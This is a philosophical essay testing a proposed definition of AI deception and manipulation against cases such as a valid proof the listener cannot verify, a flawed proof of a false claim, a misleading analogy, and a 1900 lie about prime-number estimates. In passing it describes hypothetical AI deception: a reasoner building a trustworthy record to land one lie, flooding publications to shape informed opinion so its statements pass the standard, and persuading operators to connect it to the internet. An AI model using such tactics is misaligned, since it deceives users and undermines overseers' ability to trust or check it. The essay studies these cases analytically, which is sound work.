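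With no such help, a low figure is quite believable. The better-informed Ada has the proof but still can't verify it. Two years of reading may even have lowered her opinion of it, since she has had time to learn how often long, clever arguments contain a mistake. This is most persuasive in version 2, where the reasoner has no track record. In version 1 the record is presumably public, and a defender of the definition can say that an informed Ada would take the reasoner's word for P.

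The 2024 preprint of Tarsney's paper does not discuss a proof that the listener cannot verify. The version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025 has the same definition, and its abstract does not mention such a case either. The preprint comes close when it discusses an earlier account by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, on which an AI system manipulates people if, among other things, it bypasses their rational deliberation. Tarsney points out that a system might do that merely by being so trustworthy that people believe it without deliberating. He thinks the test should be whether they would endorse the resulting beliefs on informed reflection. He therefore does not object to trust as such, but it has to lead people to beliefs they would also have reached by reflection, and with P it may not.

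In version 3, the flawed proof of the false statement Q, the definition makes the flawed proof exactly as deceptive as the valid one if informed reflection would also leave Ada at 0.6 on Q. This is a strength in some cases that are difficult for the traditional view. If a reasoner invents a proof of something it thinks is false, but the statement turns out to be true, the traditional definition implies that it hasn't deceived Ada about that statement. Tarsney's definition can still count the invented proof as deceptive, because it doesn't depend on whether the statement happens to be true. But it can't count the cheat as deceptive without also counting an honest reasoner whose proof has the same effect on her.

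In version 4, the reasoner offers an analogy that is not its real reason for accepting P, and the relevant question is why it accepts P. The real reason may not be on the public record. If the analogy convinces the actual Ada but the better-informed Ada would reserve judgement, it is deceptive. If the better-informed Ada would also think the analogy the most likely explanation, it is not deceptive, even though that explanation is wrong. Tarsney would like AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. This would make more information public, but not necessarily the reasoning behind the output.

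### Falsehoods that informed people believe

The definition can also make the opposite mistake and fail to count a liar as a deceiver. Mathematicians have long used a formula called the logarithmic integral to estimate how many prime numbers lie below a given number. By 1900 the estimate had been too high in every case anyone had checked, and a well-informed person might have been 90% confident that it always would be. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low. The first exception is far too large for anyone to have found by counting primes.

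Suppose that in 1900 Ada has a credence of 0.5 that there are no exceptions. A reasoner that already knows there are exceptions wants her to believe there are none, so it shows her the tables of primes, and her credence rises to 0.9. By the traditional definition, this is plainly deception. But 0.9 is the credence she would endorse, so her distance from it has fallen from 0.4 to zero, and by Tarsney's definition the reasoner has said nothing deceptive.

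If the system tells her the truth instead, it scores worse. Suppose it gives her a proof that nobody in 1900 can follow, and her credence in the false statement drops to 0.1 while informed people stay at 0.9. Her distance from their credence doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and the divergence rises from 0.37 to 1.76 nats. Training a system to score well by this definition would teach it not to mention the exceptions.

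One might argue that the lying reasoner deceives Ada about its own beliefs, since she wrongly assumes it thinks there are no exceptions. But a better-informed Ada might well assume the same, because she finds the claim plausible herself and the reasoner's private knowledge isn't available to humanity.

Tarsney argues that it is generally easier to lead people towards the beliefs they would hold under semi-ideal conditions than away from them. To convince someone of a statement she would accept on reflection, it is enough to give her the relevant information and time to think. This is reassuring for most everyday matters, because informed reflection usually leads to the truth. When it leads to a falsehood, the liar has the advantage, because giving Ada information and time to think would lead her to believe the falsehood.

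A powerful system might be able to make a falsehood popular, rather than rely on one that already is. Tarsney expects AI systems to produce enormous quantities of reviews, news articles and opinion essays. Whatever they publish becomes available information, so a system that published enough could change what a well-informed person would conclude. Its statements to Ada would then agree with her better-informed judgement because it had shaped that judgement.

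Other standards that depend on what people can find out have a similar weakness. *Truthful AI* concedes that those who check a system's statements will often not know which are false, so its standard also covers statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. But "the estimate is always too high" would not have seemed unacceptably likely to be false to an inspector in 1900. The standard handles the valid proof better in principle, because it depends on what the system could feasibly have worked out, and a reasoner with a valid proof of P had no reason to think that P was likely to be false. But an inspector who can't follow the proof can't easily confirm that it is valid.

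### Why not idealise further

Both errors disappear if we imagine Ada in fully ideal conditions. A perfect reasoner would give P a credence of 1. By that standard, the proof moved the actual Ada closer, from 0.5 away to 0.02 away, and the liar of 1900 moved her further, from 0.5 away to 0.9 away.

Tarsney rejects this view because we can't know what any human being would believe under such conditions. Someone would have to decide on the listener's behalf, which he thinks invites paternalism. With P, for example, we would have to know that P is true before we could say that the ideal Ada would be certain of it. Comparing Ada with her ideal self then adds nothing, and we are back to asking an outside judge whether the listener's belief is true.

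An outside judge may not seem so bad in pure mathematics, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on anyone's values. The danger is greater when the question is whether a country should expand nuclear power. An official who announced what ideally rational citizens would think about that would be giving his own opinion. Tarsney adds that paternalism is generally unnecessary where judgements about rational belief and the good are not controversial, presumably because people who see the evidence will reach the right conclusion unaided. P is an exception, because its truth has nothing to do with ideology, yet people who have seen all the evidence and thought hard about it still can't tell whether it is true.

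One could idealise the conditions further, though not fully, for instance by giving Ada more time. The definition appears to allow this, since it requires enough time for the difficulty of the question. For a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that might mean more than a lifetime of reading. But Tarsney also wants conditions in which we could place people, or something reasonably close, and no one has that long. So for the longest proofs, "enough time" has to mean less time than checking the argument would take, and there is no obvious place to set the limit.

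### Putting people in semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney requires the conditions to be feasible because he wants what people would endorse to be something we can find out empirically. He suggests that researchers could assess a system by recording what many people believe about many questions at the outset, what they believe after reading the system's output, and what they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as anyone can arrange. He concedes that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model and that nobody could do it for every customised variant, so he would hand much of the task to other AI systems.

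*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports a small, related experiment on whether software could predict people's considered judgements from their quick ones. More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgements as probabilities. Some questions called for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Volunteers answered these within 15 seconds, could revise their answer over the next 60, and then had up to 180 more. For claims by American politicians and journalists, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds and could search the web.

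The slow judgements were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than Evans and colleagues had expected. People often began at 50% and grew more confident either way as they thought. The researchers also found it hard to distinguish real differences between individuals from noise, which suggests that it would be hard to predict what a particular listener would endorse, as Tarsney's definition requires. They say that their data have serious limitations, and eight minutes is not much time for reflection, so the experiment shows little about what weeks of study would do.

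More important for Ada, every question in the experiment had a known answer. The researchers had worked out the estimates themselves, and professional fact-checkers had ruled on the political claims, so the researchers could see that extra time was bringing people closer to the truth. We have no known answer for P to compare the considered judgements with. If two years of study takes people from 0.5 to 0.6, they may be moving slowly towards a truth that the reasoner has already reached, or they may be as far as human beings can get. Success on questions with known answers would not tell us which.

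If evaluators tested the proofs of P and Q, they would get identical results, although only one of the proofs is valid. In each case, people's credence would start at 0.5, rise to 0.98 after they read the proof, and settle at 0.6 after long study. The evaluators would learn that both proofs raise people's credence above the level they would reach by themselves. A system that is misleading people would have this effect, but so would one that knows more than they do.

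The evaluators also have to decide whether to show the proof they are testing to the people in semi-ideal conditions. The definition says they should if the proof is public. But a sufficiently persuasive reasoner might convince those people as thoroughly as it convinced Ada, even with the flawed proof of Q. They would then endorse 0.98, and the flawed proof would pass. If the evaluators withhold the proof, its persuasive power can't distort the result, but this also removes the best evidence for P, so the valid proof is more likely to fail.

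## Replies that keep the idealised definition

Anyone who likes Tarsney's definition but not what it implies about the valid proof can try to repair it. The repair could give the better-informed Ada more time, more talent, or a different idea of what to recommend. One could also accept the implication, or say that the definition doesn't apply to questions like P. Tarsney supplies material for some of these replies, but he doesn't discuss a proof that the listener can't check, so he hasn't made most of them himself.

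A successful repair would classify the flawed proof of Q as deceptive but not the proof of P. Ideally, it would also reverse the verdicts on the case of 1900, in which a liar encouraged the popular belief that the logarithmic integral always overestimates the number of primes, and an honest reasoner gave Ada a proof that it does not. The current definition counts only the honest reasoner's statement as deceptive.

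### Counting the proof and allowing more time

The figure of 0.6 was for Ada after two years of study. But the definition assumes she has enough time for the difficulty of the question, and two years is not enough for a proof that takes 164 years to read. A defender of the definition can therefore give her as long as she needs. He can also count the proof as available information even if the reasoner has shown it to nobody else.

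Suppose that before she starts reading, Ada thinks there is a 50% chance that a proof like this contains a fatal error, and that she would miss such an error one time in ten. If she reads to the end and finds nothing, the chance that the proof is valid rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If she also thinks P has a 50% chance of being true even if the proof is flawed, she will endorse a credence of about 0.95 in P. The actual Ada's 0.98 is far closer to this than her original 0.5 was, so the proof is not deceptive. A second, independent reading that also found no error would raise the credence she endorses to about 0.995.

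The length of the proof doesn't appear in this calculation. If the proof were ten times as long but Ada's chance of missing the error stayed the same, she would end up equally confident.

If Ada had time to work through Q, she would find the flaw nine times in ten and go back to 0.5 or below. Q took the actual Ada to 0.98, so it is deceptive. This reply distinguishes the two proofs by their content, so it works equally well in version 2, where the reasoner has no track record. It also helps the honest reasoner of 1900, because Ada would endorse a credence near zero in the popular belief if she had time to work through the reasoner's proof.

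The liar of 1900 is harder to catch, because it showed Ada only accurate tables. To see that they were misleading, she would have to discover what Littlewood proved in 1914. He needed no new observations, so someone who thought for long enough in 1900 might have found the proof. But if "adequate time" includes time to make any discovery that thinking alone could produce, nobody can say how long that is. Tarsney also doesn't assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well, so even a very long time might not be enough.

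The main problem is that nobody lives long enough to complete the test. We could share the pages among 1,640 readers and finish in about five weeks, but each reader would have to trust the other 1,639, and Ada would have to trust them too. The reply would no longer be about what she could confirm by thinking for longer.

More time also doesn't help if Ada can't form the concepts in an argument and the argument, unlike a formal proof, can't be broken into steps she can follow. Suppose the reasoner correctly explains the collapse of a fishery by a pattern in the data that no human mind can grasp. Ada could study the explanation for a thousand years and be no closer to knowing whether it was true.

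### Recommending trust

Tarsney's better-informed Ada recommends whatever belief suits the actual Ada's circumstances. The actual Ada has only an afternoon and can't check the proof, so the better-informed Ada might reasonably recommend that she trust a reliable source, even if neither of them could follow its reasoning.

Many philosophers explain what people have reason to do by appealing to an improved version of the person, who is better informed and more rational. This reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of theory that do so. On an ideal-exemplar theory, you have reason to do what the improved version of you would want to do herself. On an ideal-adviser theory, you have reason to do what she would want *you* to do, taking your limitations into account.

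Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, explains the difference with an example that the philosopher Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A woman loses badly at squash and is so furious that she wants to hit her opponent with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would go over and shake hands. But if the actual player went over, she wouldn't be able to stop herself hitting her opponent. An exemplar theory implies that she should go over anyway, whereas a sensible adviser would tell her to walk off the court and calm down. Johnson (1997), however, argues in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* that exemplar theories can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms.

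In Ada's case the two theories could differ as follows. After two years of study, the better-informed Ada can't shake off her doubts, and her own credence stays at 0.6. But she has also learned that people who go by their own judgement of such proofs do worse than people who simply trust the reasoner. As an exemplar, she sets the standard at 0.6. As an adviser, she can tell the actual Ada not to copy her and to go by the reasoner's record instead. (A more consistent person would take her own advice, in which case it would make no difference which theory we used.)

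Suppose the reasoner has been right about 990 of 1,000 questions that people could check. If that record is a fair guide to P, which is a large assumption, the better-informed Ada might endorse a credence of about 0.99. The actual Ada's credence was 0.49 away from this figure before the proof and 0.01 away after it, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 0.64 to 0.003 nats. So the proof is not deceptive in version 1.

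However, the proof contributes nothing to this result. If the reasoner had handed Ada a card that said "P is true", and she had believed it to the same degree, the calculation would have been the same. In version 2 there is no record, so the better-informed Ada has no reason to recommend more than 0.6, and the same proof is deceptive.

The record needn't be very good. By simple distance, the proof passes if Ada would endorse anything above 0.74. A source that was right three times out of four could therefore leave her almost certain without deceiving her, because her belief would still end up closer to the one she would endorse than it was before.

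Version 3 is more awkward. If the reasoner that gives Ada the flawed proof of Q has the same record, the better-informed Ada will recommend trusting it about Q as well. At 99% accuracy, about ten of its next 1,000 claims will be false, and by this standard none of the ten would count as deceptive. That seems fair if they are honest mistakes. But a reasoner could build up a good record so that people will believe a single lie, and that lie would not count as deceptive either.

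A defender might hope to avoid this by giving the adviser more information than Ada has. The adviser does need more. If she recommended whatever belief Ada's own evidence supported, the most skilful frauds would not be deceptive, because they provide excellent evidence. Someone buying a car that has been in a serious accident may have every reason to think it is in good condition, but an adviser who had seen the insurer's records would tell her not to believe that. With Q, there may be no comparable information. The adviser can't find the flaw either, so she has only the reasoner's reputation to go on.

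In the 1900 case, the idealised definition doesn't count the honest reasoner as deceptive if informed people can take its record into account. They thought the odds were 9 to 1 that there were no exceptions. If a reasoner with a 99% record, whose errors were equally likely in either direction, told them that there were exceptions, they should multiply the odds for exceptions by 99. That makes the odds 11 to 1 in favour of exceptions, which leaves a credence of about 0.08 that there are none. The honest reasoner lowered Ada's credence that there were none from 0.5 to 0.1, which is almost exactly right. But if the liar had the same record, informed people should have raised their credence in the popular falsehood from 0.9 to more than 0.99 on its word.

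### Giving Ada the reasoner's powers

We could instead imagine an Ada with the same speed, memory and concepts as the reasoner talking to her. She wouldn't have to be a perfect reasoner. She would see that the proof of P is valid and, if the reasoner could see it, that the proof of Q is not. In 1900 she would know that the popular belief was false. Almost every verdict would then match the one most people would give without a definition.

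This reply also helps with Thormann's complaint that Tarsney's definition covers honest mistakes. If the reasoner was wrong about Q, and would have been wrong however long it thought, an equally able Ada would make the same mistake. She would endorse the belief that the proof produced, so the proof would not be deceptive. But if the reasoner knew that Q was false, she would know it too, and the proof would be deceptive. This is close to the traditional definition, but it doesn't require us to say that a machine has beliefs. A mistake that public information would correct would still count as deception.

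The idealised Ada has very little in common with the actual Ada. Moral philosophers have faced a similar difficulty with full-information theories of well-being, on which what is good for you is what you would want if you knew everything relevant. The idea is attractive because people often want things out of ignorance, as when someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. Henry Sidgwick considered a version in 1874. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed an adviser version, on which your good is what you would want your actual self to want if you were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning.

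#### The conditional fallacy

Railton's version is partly a response to the conditional fallacy. If we define something about a person by what would be true of her under some condition, the definition can go wrong when meeting that condition would change the thing being defined. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, gives the example of someone who has a reason to go to the library because there is something she doesn't know. If she were fully informed, she would have no need to go. So if her reasons were whatever would motivate her fully informed self, she would have no reason to go now. Robertson discusses Sobel's term for reasons that disappear in this way, "fragile" reasons.

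Some of Ada's beliefs are fragile too. Suppose the reasoner tells her, truthfully, that she can't verify its proof. An Ada with the reasoner's powers could verify it easily, so if we judged the warning by what that Ada would believe about herself, we would have to call it deceptive. We would also have to call a friend deceptive for pointing out that Ada hasn't checked the proof and persuading her to lower her credence in P from 0.98 to 0.9, because the more able Ada is certain of P.

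An adviser avoids the mistake about the warning, because she knows that the actual Ada can't verify the proof, but it is less clear what she would say about the friend. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, complains that the adviser theory of well-being doesn't specify what standards the adviser should use, and this reply doesn't either. If she wants Ada to believe what is true, she will recommend certainty, and the friend's sensible caution will count as deceptive. If she wants Ada to believe only what Ada has grounds for, she will have to rely on the reasoner's record and anything else available to Ada. The adviser's own brilliance then makes no difference, and the reply becomes the same as the one about trust.

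Shemmer proposes that, at a minimum, the adviser should recommend only what the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. This requires that someone she reasonably trusts could see the justification. If Ada's idealised self advises her to be certain of P, the reasoner may be the only one who can see the justification. Ada could then reasonably accept the advice only if she reasonably trusts the reasoner, but whether to trust the reasoner is what she needed advice about.

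He also imagines you receiving a message supposedly from your fully informed self. To act on it, you would have to believe that it came from you at another time, and that the sender was fully informed and rational. Such a message would be no easier for Ada to check than a proof from a brilliant stranger.

Even conversation with an adviser can cause the fallacy. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, criticises a theory on which you have a reason to do something only if an ideal adviser could talk you into being motivated to do it. His counterexample is a lonely, very introverted woman who has an excellent reason to call an old friend. Any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking to the adviser she would no longer want to call. A definition of deception that relied on such a conversation would have a similar problem with questions about Ada's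 own state of mind. If she believed that she had never discussed P with an expert, talking to the adviser about P would make that belief false.

#### Knowing too much

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, sets out four of his objections and applies them to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). Under this proposal for machine ethics, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

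One objection is that a person has many idealised versions, because her outlook changes over time, and they may give conflicting advice. A second is that perhaps nobody can judge certain lives without having lived them, and living one may spoil your judgement of another. An idealised person might therefore have to live each life in turn, forgetting it before she started the next. The third objection is that when all the memories came back, she might be unable to judge the lives fairly, or she might go mad. The fourth is that someone used to a perfect existence might conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. The post suggests that simulating several versions of the person and letting them vote and trade, as in a parliament, could avoid at least the first three problems.

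Most of these objections matter little in the case of P, because nobody has to live a particular life to find out whether a theorem is true, and very able versions of Ada ought to agree about it. The objections are more serious for Tarsney's definition of manipulation, which uses the same imagined conditions to judge choices. Very able versions of Ada could easily disagree about whether she should have children. Sobel's last objection also has a counterpart for beliefs. A being far more able than Ada might decide that a simple falsehood was the most suitable thing for her to believe, as adults sometimes decide for small children.

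Connie Rosati objects that a fully informed version of a person may not care about the same things as the actual person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Rosati also argues that the idea of full information is incoherent. To compare a life of sympathy with a life of determined insensitivity, the fully informed self would have to appreciate each as someone living it would, and anyone who could do that might have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine.

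He also points out that Rosati's objections apply only to full information. If the adviser knew only what the person was capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the theory. That favours Tarsney's modest conditions over giving Ada the reasoner's mind.

#### Why imagine Ada at all?

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that a person's desires determine what is good for her should look at her idealised desires instead of her actual ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses Enoch's analogy of a watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right and there would be nothing to improve.

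Sobel replies that information helps people appreciate what their options would be like. Cleansing your palate between ice creams may help you find out which you prefer, and this doesn't assume that there is a correct favourite. That is a good answer for preferences about ice cream, but P is a matter of fact, like what time it is. The only reason to give Ada a better mind is to make her more likely to be right about P, and if that is the aim, we could just ask whether P is true.

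Tarsney would also have a practical objection, since he rejects full idealisation as an invitation to paternalism. To find out what Ada would believe if she had the reasoner's powers, a regulator would have to rely on the reasoner itself, which is the suspected deceiver, or on something equally able.

### Accepting the verdict

The simplest reply is that the proof *is* deceptive in the sense that matters for machines. Tarsney wants a stricter standard for them than for people, and a strict standard will sometimes count innocent persuasion as deceptive. On this view, because Ada can't distinguish the proof of P from the proof of Q, a machine shouldn't try to convince her of either if she would be reckless to believe one of them.

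He has several reasons for strictness besides the gap in ability. One is that people may come to rely on AI assistants for a wide range of tasks as blindly as he trusts his navigation app, which could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. Another is that a party that got access to a new system a few months before its rivals might gain a large advantage in an election before anyone had learned to be sceptical, whereas competing persuaders in human politics often offset one another. *Sophistry on steroids*, a paper on persuasive AI, raises the related worry that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the arguments people use to discuss moral and political issues.

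Strict rules may also be easier to enforce on AI systems. Tarsney quotes three reasons from *Truthful AI*: they might be able to meet higher standards consistently, their freedom to lie may matter less than a person's, and monitoring them could be much cheaper.

On the other hand, he doesn't think intelligence makes anyone irresistible. Plato could not persuade the Syracusans to adopt the political system of his *Republic*, and Einstein could not persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons. But a system with bad aims might need only one or two successes, such as persuading its operators to connect it to the internet.

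The value of strictness depends on how reliable the reasoner is. In the earlier bet, Ada can win £10 or lose £30, and she accepts at a credence of 0.98 but declines at 0.6. If only 60% of the statements the reasoner proves are true, she loses an average of £6 each time she accepts, so a rule that kept her credence at 0.6 would save her £6 a bet. If 99% are true, she gains an average of £9.60 each time, so the same rule would cost her £9.60 a bet.

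Keeping the idealised definition does the most harm when a system has worked out something important that nobody else can confirm. Suppose a system correctly calculates that a bridge will fall in the next big storm. Engineers who have studied all the public evidence put the chance at 10%. Closing the bridge would cost the town £1 million, and a collapse would cost £5 million. At 10%, the expected loss from leaving it open is £500,000, so the mayor leaves it open. If the system convinced her that the chance was 90%, she would close it. By Tarsney's definitions, the system would have deceived her about the danger and manipulated her into a choice that she would think worse if she were better informed. To comply with the standard, the system would have to let her leave the bridge open until it collapsed.

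Since a statement can be any length, the system could still give Ada its proof along with a warning that nobody has checked it and that people who study it for two years end up at about 0.6. If she then settled at 0.6, the statement as a whole would not be deceptive. This form of the standard therefore lets machines publish their discoveries but not convince people that they are true.

Tarsney's proposals are milder than the word "deceptive" may suggest. He would like "defensive systems", AI programs that add relevant context to what other systems produce, rather than a ban on all potentially misleading AI content in areas such as marketing and politics. He describes using such systems as "minimal paternalism". A defensive system might add a note to the proof of P saying that experts disagree about it. People could train it by rewarding notes that bring readers' beliefs closer to those others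 have reached after long inquiry.

Such a note would help someone reading the proof of Q, but with P it would lead Ada away from the truth. In 1900 it would have stated, accurately, that informed people were 90% confident the honest reasoner was wrong. A strict standard is easier to defend when it errs only on the side of caution, but this one would also have allowed the liar's tables without correction.

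Keeping the idealised definition could also make the word "deceptive" less useful. Thormann notes that the definition covers hallucinations, the falsehoods that language models produce without any apparent purpose, if readers find them convincing. If an accusation of deception can mean that a machine lied, made a mistake, or gave a sound argument that people could not check, people will have reason to ignore such accusations. Tarsney uses "misleading" as a general term for both deception and manipulation. A regulator might do better to use that word, although it is still a strange description of a valid proof.

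### Keeping to questions that people can settle

A defender could also say that the definition was designed for questions that informed people can usually answer, such as whether most people would pay more tax under a politician's plan, or whether a certain group commits more crime than others. Their considered judgement is a good standard for those questions, but they have no settled judgement about P to compare Ada's belief with, and 0.6 reflects little more than their inability to decide. We could therefore apply the definition only to questions that informed people can settle.

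The definition would then not determine whether the proof of P is deceptive with respect to P. This avoids the absurd verdict but leaves Ada unprotected against the proof of Q. A dishonest reasoner would have good reason to concentrate on questions that people can't settle, because it is hardest to catch there.

Someone would also have to decide which questions people can settle. In 1900 a careful mathematician would have said that the question about primes was open, because nobody had proved anything either way, so the definition would have applied to neither the liar nor the honest reasoner. But a popular falsehood can look settled to the people who believe it. A less careful official might have thought 90% agreement was close enough, and the liar would again have passed.

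The restriction limits the definition less than it seems to, however, because Tarsney's definition always concerns a particular question, and there are many questions about a proof besides whether P is true. Informed people can settle some of these, such as whether any expert has checked the proof or how often the reasoner has been right before. If the proof's presentation left Ada with the false impression that experts had approved it, the presentation would be deceptive about that, whether or not P is true.

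Suppose, in the mathematical case, that the reasoner writes both proofs in Hilbert's small steps. Nobody can read all of them, but anyone with some training can check whether a given line, say line 4,000, follows from the lines before it. By convincing Ada that either proof is valid, the reasoner convinces her that every line in it follows. This is true of the proof of P, and a better-informed Ada would agree about any line she looked at. But at least one line in the proof of Q doesn't follow, and she would see that if someone showed it to her. Only the proof of Q is therefore deceptive about any of its lines.

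This distinguishes the two proofs without requiring a track record, superhuman powers or 164 years of reading. Ada can't use it to find out which proof she has been given, since finding one bad line among millions is a separate problem, but she can't use the traditional definition for that either. Its main limitation is that it applies only to arguments made of steps that people can judge one at a time. An explanation that relies on concepts people can't form has no such steps, and one that relies on secret measurements has premises they can't examine. It also would not have identified the liar of 1900, because every entry in the liar's tables was correct.

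A defender could use the traditional definition where the idealised one doesn't apply. He would then have to find out what the machine believed and what it was trying to make people believe, which Tarsney hoped to avoid.

The table is based on the assumption that, without any repair, informed reflection would leave Ada at 0.6 on both P and Q, and at 0.9 on the popular belief of 1900.

| Reply | Version 1: valid proof, good record | Version 2: valid proof, no record | Version 3: flawed proof of Q | 1900: the lie | 1900: the honest proof |
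|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Count the proof and allow enough time | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive, unless Ada has time to discover the exceptions | Not deceptive |
| Recommend trust in a reliable source | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive only if the reasoner lacks a good record | Not deceptive | Deceptive only if the reasoner lacks a good record |
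| Give Ada the reasoner's powers | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive, unless the reasoner could not have found the error | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Accept a strict standard | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Keep to questions that people can settle | No verdict on P | No verdict on P | No verdict on Q, but deceptive about the faulty line | No verdict, if people recognise that the question is open | No verdict, if people recognise that the question is open |

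## The view that the manner of persuading decides

A reasoner with a good track record could persuade Ada of P without any proof, by sincerely telling her that she is gifted and that gifted people tend to see at once that P is true. Suppose this flattery raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.98. By the traditional definition, the reasoner hasn't deceived her about P, because P is true. The flattery isn't deceptive about P by Tarsney's definition either, if a better-informed Ada would trust the reasoner's record and so endorse a credence of about 0.98. Most people would still object to the method.

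The third answer starts from that objection. Its supporters look at how a speaker changed someone's mind, and call it manipulation if the method was faulty. Giving Ada a proof she can't check could then be manipulative without being deceptive. But philosophers disagree about what makes a method faulty.

### Does the proof go round her reason?

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to deliberate rationally. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, made it part of a definition for AI systems that act only by producing text. They call a system's communication manipulative if the listener responds in a way that benefits the system, for any of these reasons:

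1. the system has bypassed her rational deliberation;
2. she has adopted a faulty mental state; or
3. the system is putting pressure on her by making it costly to refuse.

They included the benefit condition to exclude mere errors, and they suggest judging benefit by the system's training objective. Suppose one company trained its reasoner to produce valid proofs, another trained its reasoner to convince readers, and both reasoners give Ada the same proof. By that standard, her belief benefits only the second reasoner, so only the second can be manipulating her.

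Whether it *is* manipulating her depends on whether the proof bypassed her deliberation, and there is a good case that it did. The text is a proof because every line follows from earlier ones, but this had almost nothing to do with her change of mind. Suppose Ada would find a flaw in one in five convincing arguments for false statements, and never in an argument for a true one. Finding no flaw should then multiply her odds by 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, which would raise her credence from 0.5 to only 0.56. Reaching 0.98 takes a factor of 49, so the remaining factor of about 39 has to come from her opinion of the reasoner or from the look of the proof.

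However, deciding whom to believe is also a use of reason. If Ada thinks, "It has been right about 98 of 100 comparable statements, and it stands by this one," she has deliberated and reached a sensible conclusion. She is free to ask questions or think about it overnight. Reflection tends to weaken the effect of flattery, but in version 1, where the reasoner has a good record, it should leave Ada's belief unchanged.

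*Sophistry on steroids* adopts Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition of rational persuasion. The speaker must change the listener's attitude only by giving her reasons, the listener must change it because she recognises some of those reasons, and the speaker must intend all this. Ada's case is unusual because the reasoner gave her the steps of a proof, but she can't recognise them as reasons for P. She does recognise the reasoner's record as a reason, but the reasoner may never have mentioned it. If the reasoner also cited its record, it would be giving her the reason that persuades her, and its persuasion in version 1 would fit the definition much better. In version 2 it has no record to cite.

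Even if the proof did bypass Ada's reason, it might not be manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people often accept testimony without consciously deliberating, because they think well of the source, yet nobody has manipulated them. Conversely, charm and peer pressure can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their rationality. Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad, since it could cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, or a joke that works by creating a brief false belief. They accept this because they would rather know about such influence, even when it does people good.

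The bypassing test also has trouble with version 4, where the reasoner offers an analogy that is not its real reason for accepting P. Ada can follow the whole analogy, so it engages her deliberation more fully than the proof does. By this test alone, the honest proof looks worse than the misleading analogy. Ada has a false belief about the reasoner's reasons, so Kenton and colleagues can still call the analogy manipulative under their second condition if her response benefits the reasoner, which it may well do. They observe that a simple lie is sometimes easier to convey than a complicated truth, so a system rewarded for convincing people would have an incentive to replace its proofs with analogies.

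### Hidden influence and ideals of belief

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". In version 1 every line of the proof is on the page, but how it influences Ada may be hidden from her. She may think she believes P because she followed the argument, when she believes it mostly because the argument impressed her. The reasoner can correct this by telling her. In version 4 the reasoner has hidden its actual reason for accepting P, and Ada could not discover that reason by reading the analogy more carefully.

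*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) goes further, holding that deception and a lack of transparency *always* circumvent people's rational decision-making. This is plausible if a system lacks transparency only when it conceals something. But if an argument lacks transparency whenever the listener can't follow it, the claim implausibly implies that a correct calculus proof circumvents the reason of anyone who hasn't studied calculus.

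Klenk objects that manipulation needn't be hidden. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh baking, and buyers may feel at home even though they know why the agent did it. A website may make cancelling a subscription so tedious that customers give up, even though they know what the company is doing. Ada, too, could know that the proof was swaying her and still be unable to tell whether it should. Klenk also worries that defining manipulation as hidden shifts the burden to its victims, who would be expected to get better at noticing it.

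Other philosophers look at the state the influence leaves the listener in. Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Anne Barnhill's account, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, adds that falling short in this way is typically not in the person's best interests.

A true belief can still fall short of an ideal. One ideal is that a person's confidence should match her grounds. Ada's does in version 1, if the record is a fair guide to P, but in version 2 she is just as confident with little more than appearances to go on. This approach therefore distinguishes the two versions, even though the proof may be the same in both. But Noggle also requires that the speaker be *trying* to produce the fault. An honest reasoner in version 2 isn't trying to make Ada overconfident, whereas one that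 padded its proof to 500 pages because long proofs impress her would be. Barnhill's addition makes little difference here, because overconfidence is typically bad for people, even though it does Ada no harm when P is true. It matters more in version 4, where Ada's mistake about the reasoner's reasons may be in her interest if the analogy helps her learn the subject. In that case, the reasoner may not have manipulated her.

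### Sound arguments from an indifferent speaker

Cohen, citing Moti Gorin among others, notes that a speaker can use rational argument to manipulate. If the argument is sound, the fault must lie in why the speaker gave it. A clear example is the reasoner that chose a valid proof only for its persuasive power and would have used a fallacy just as readily.

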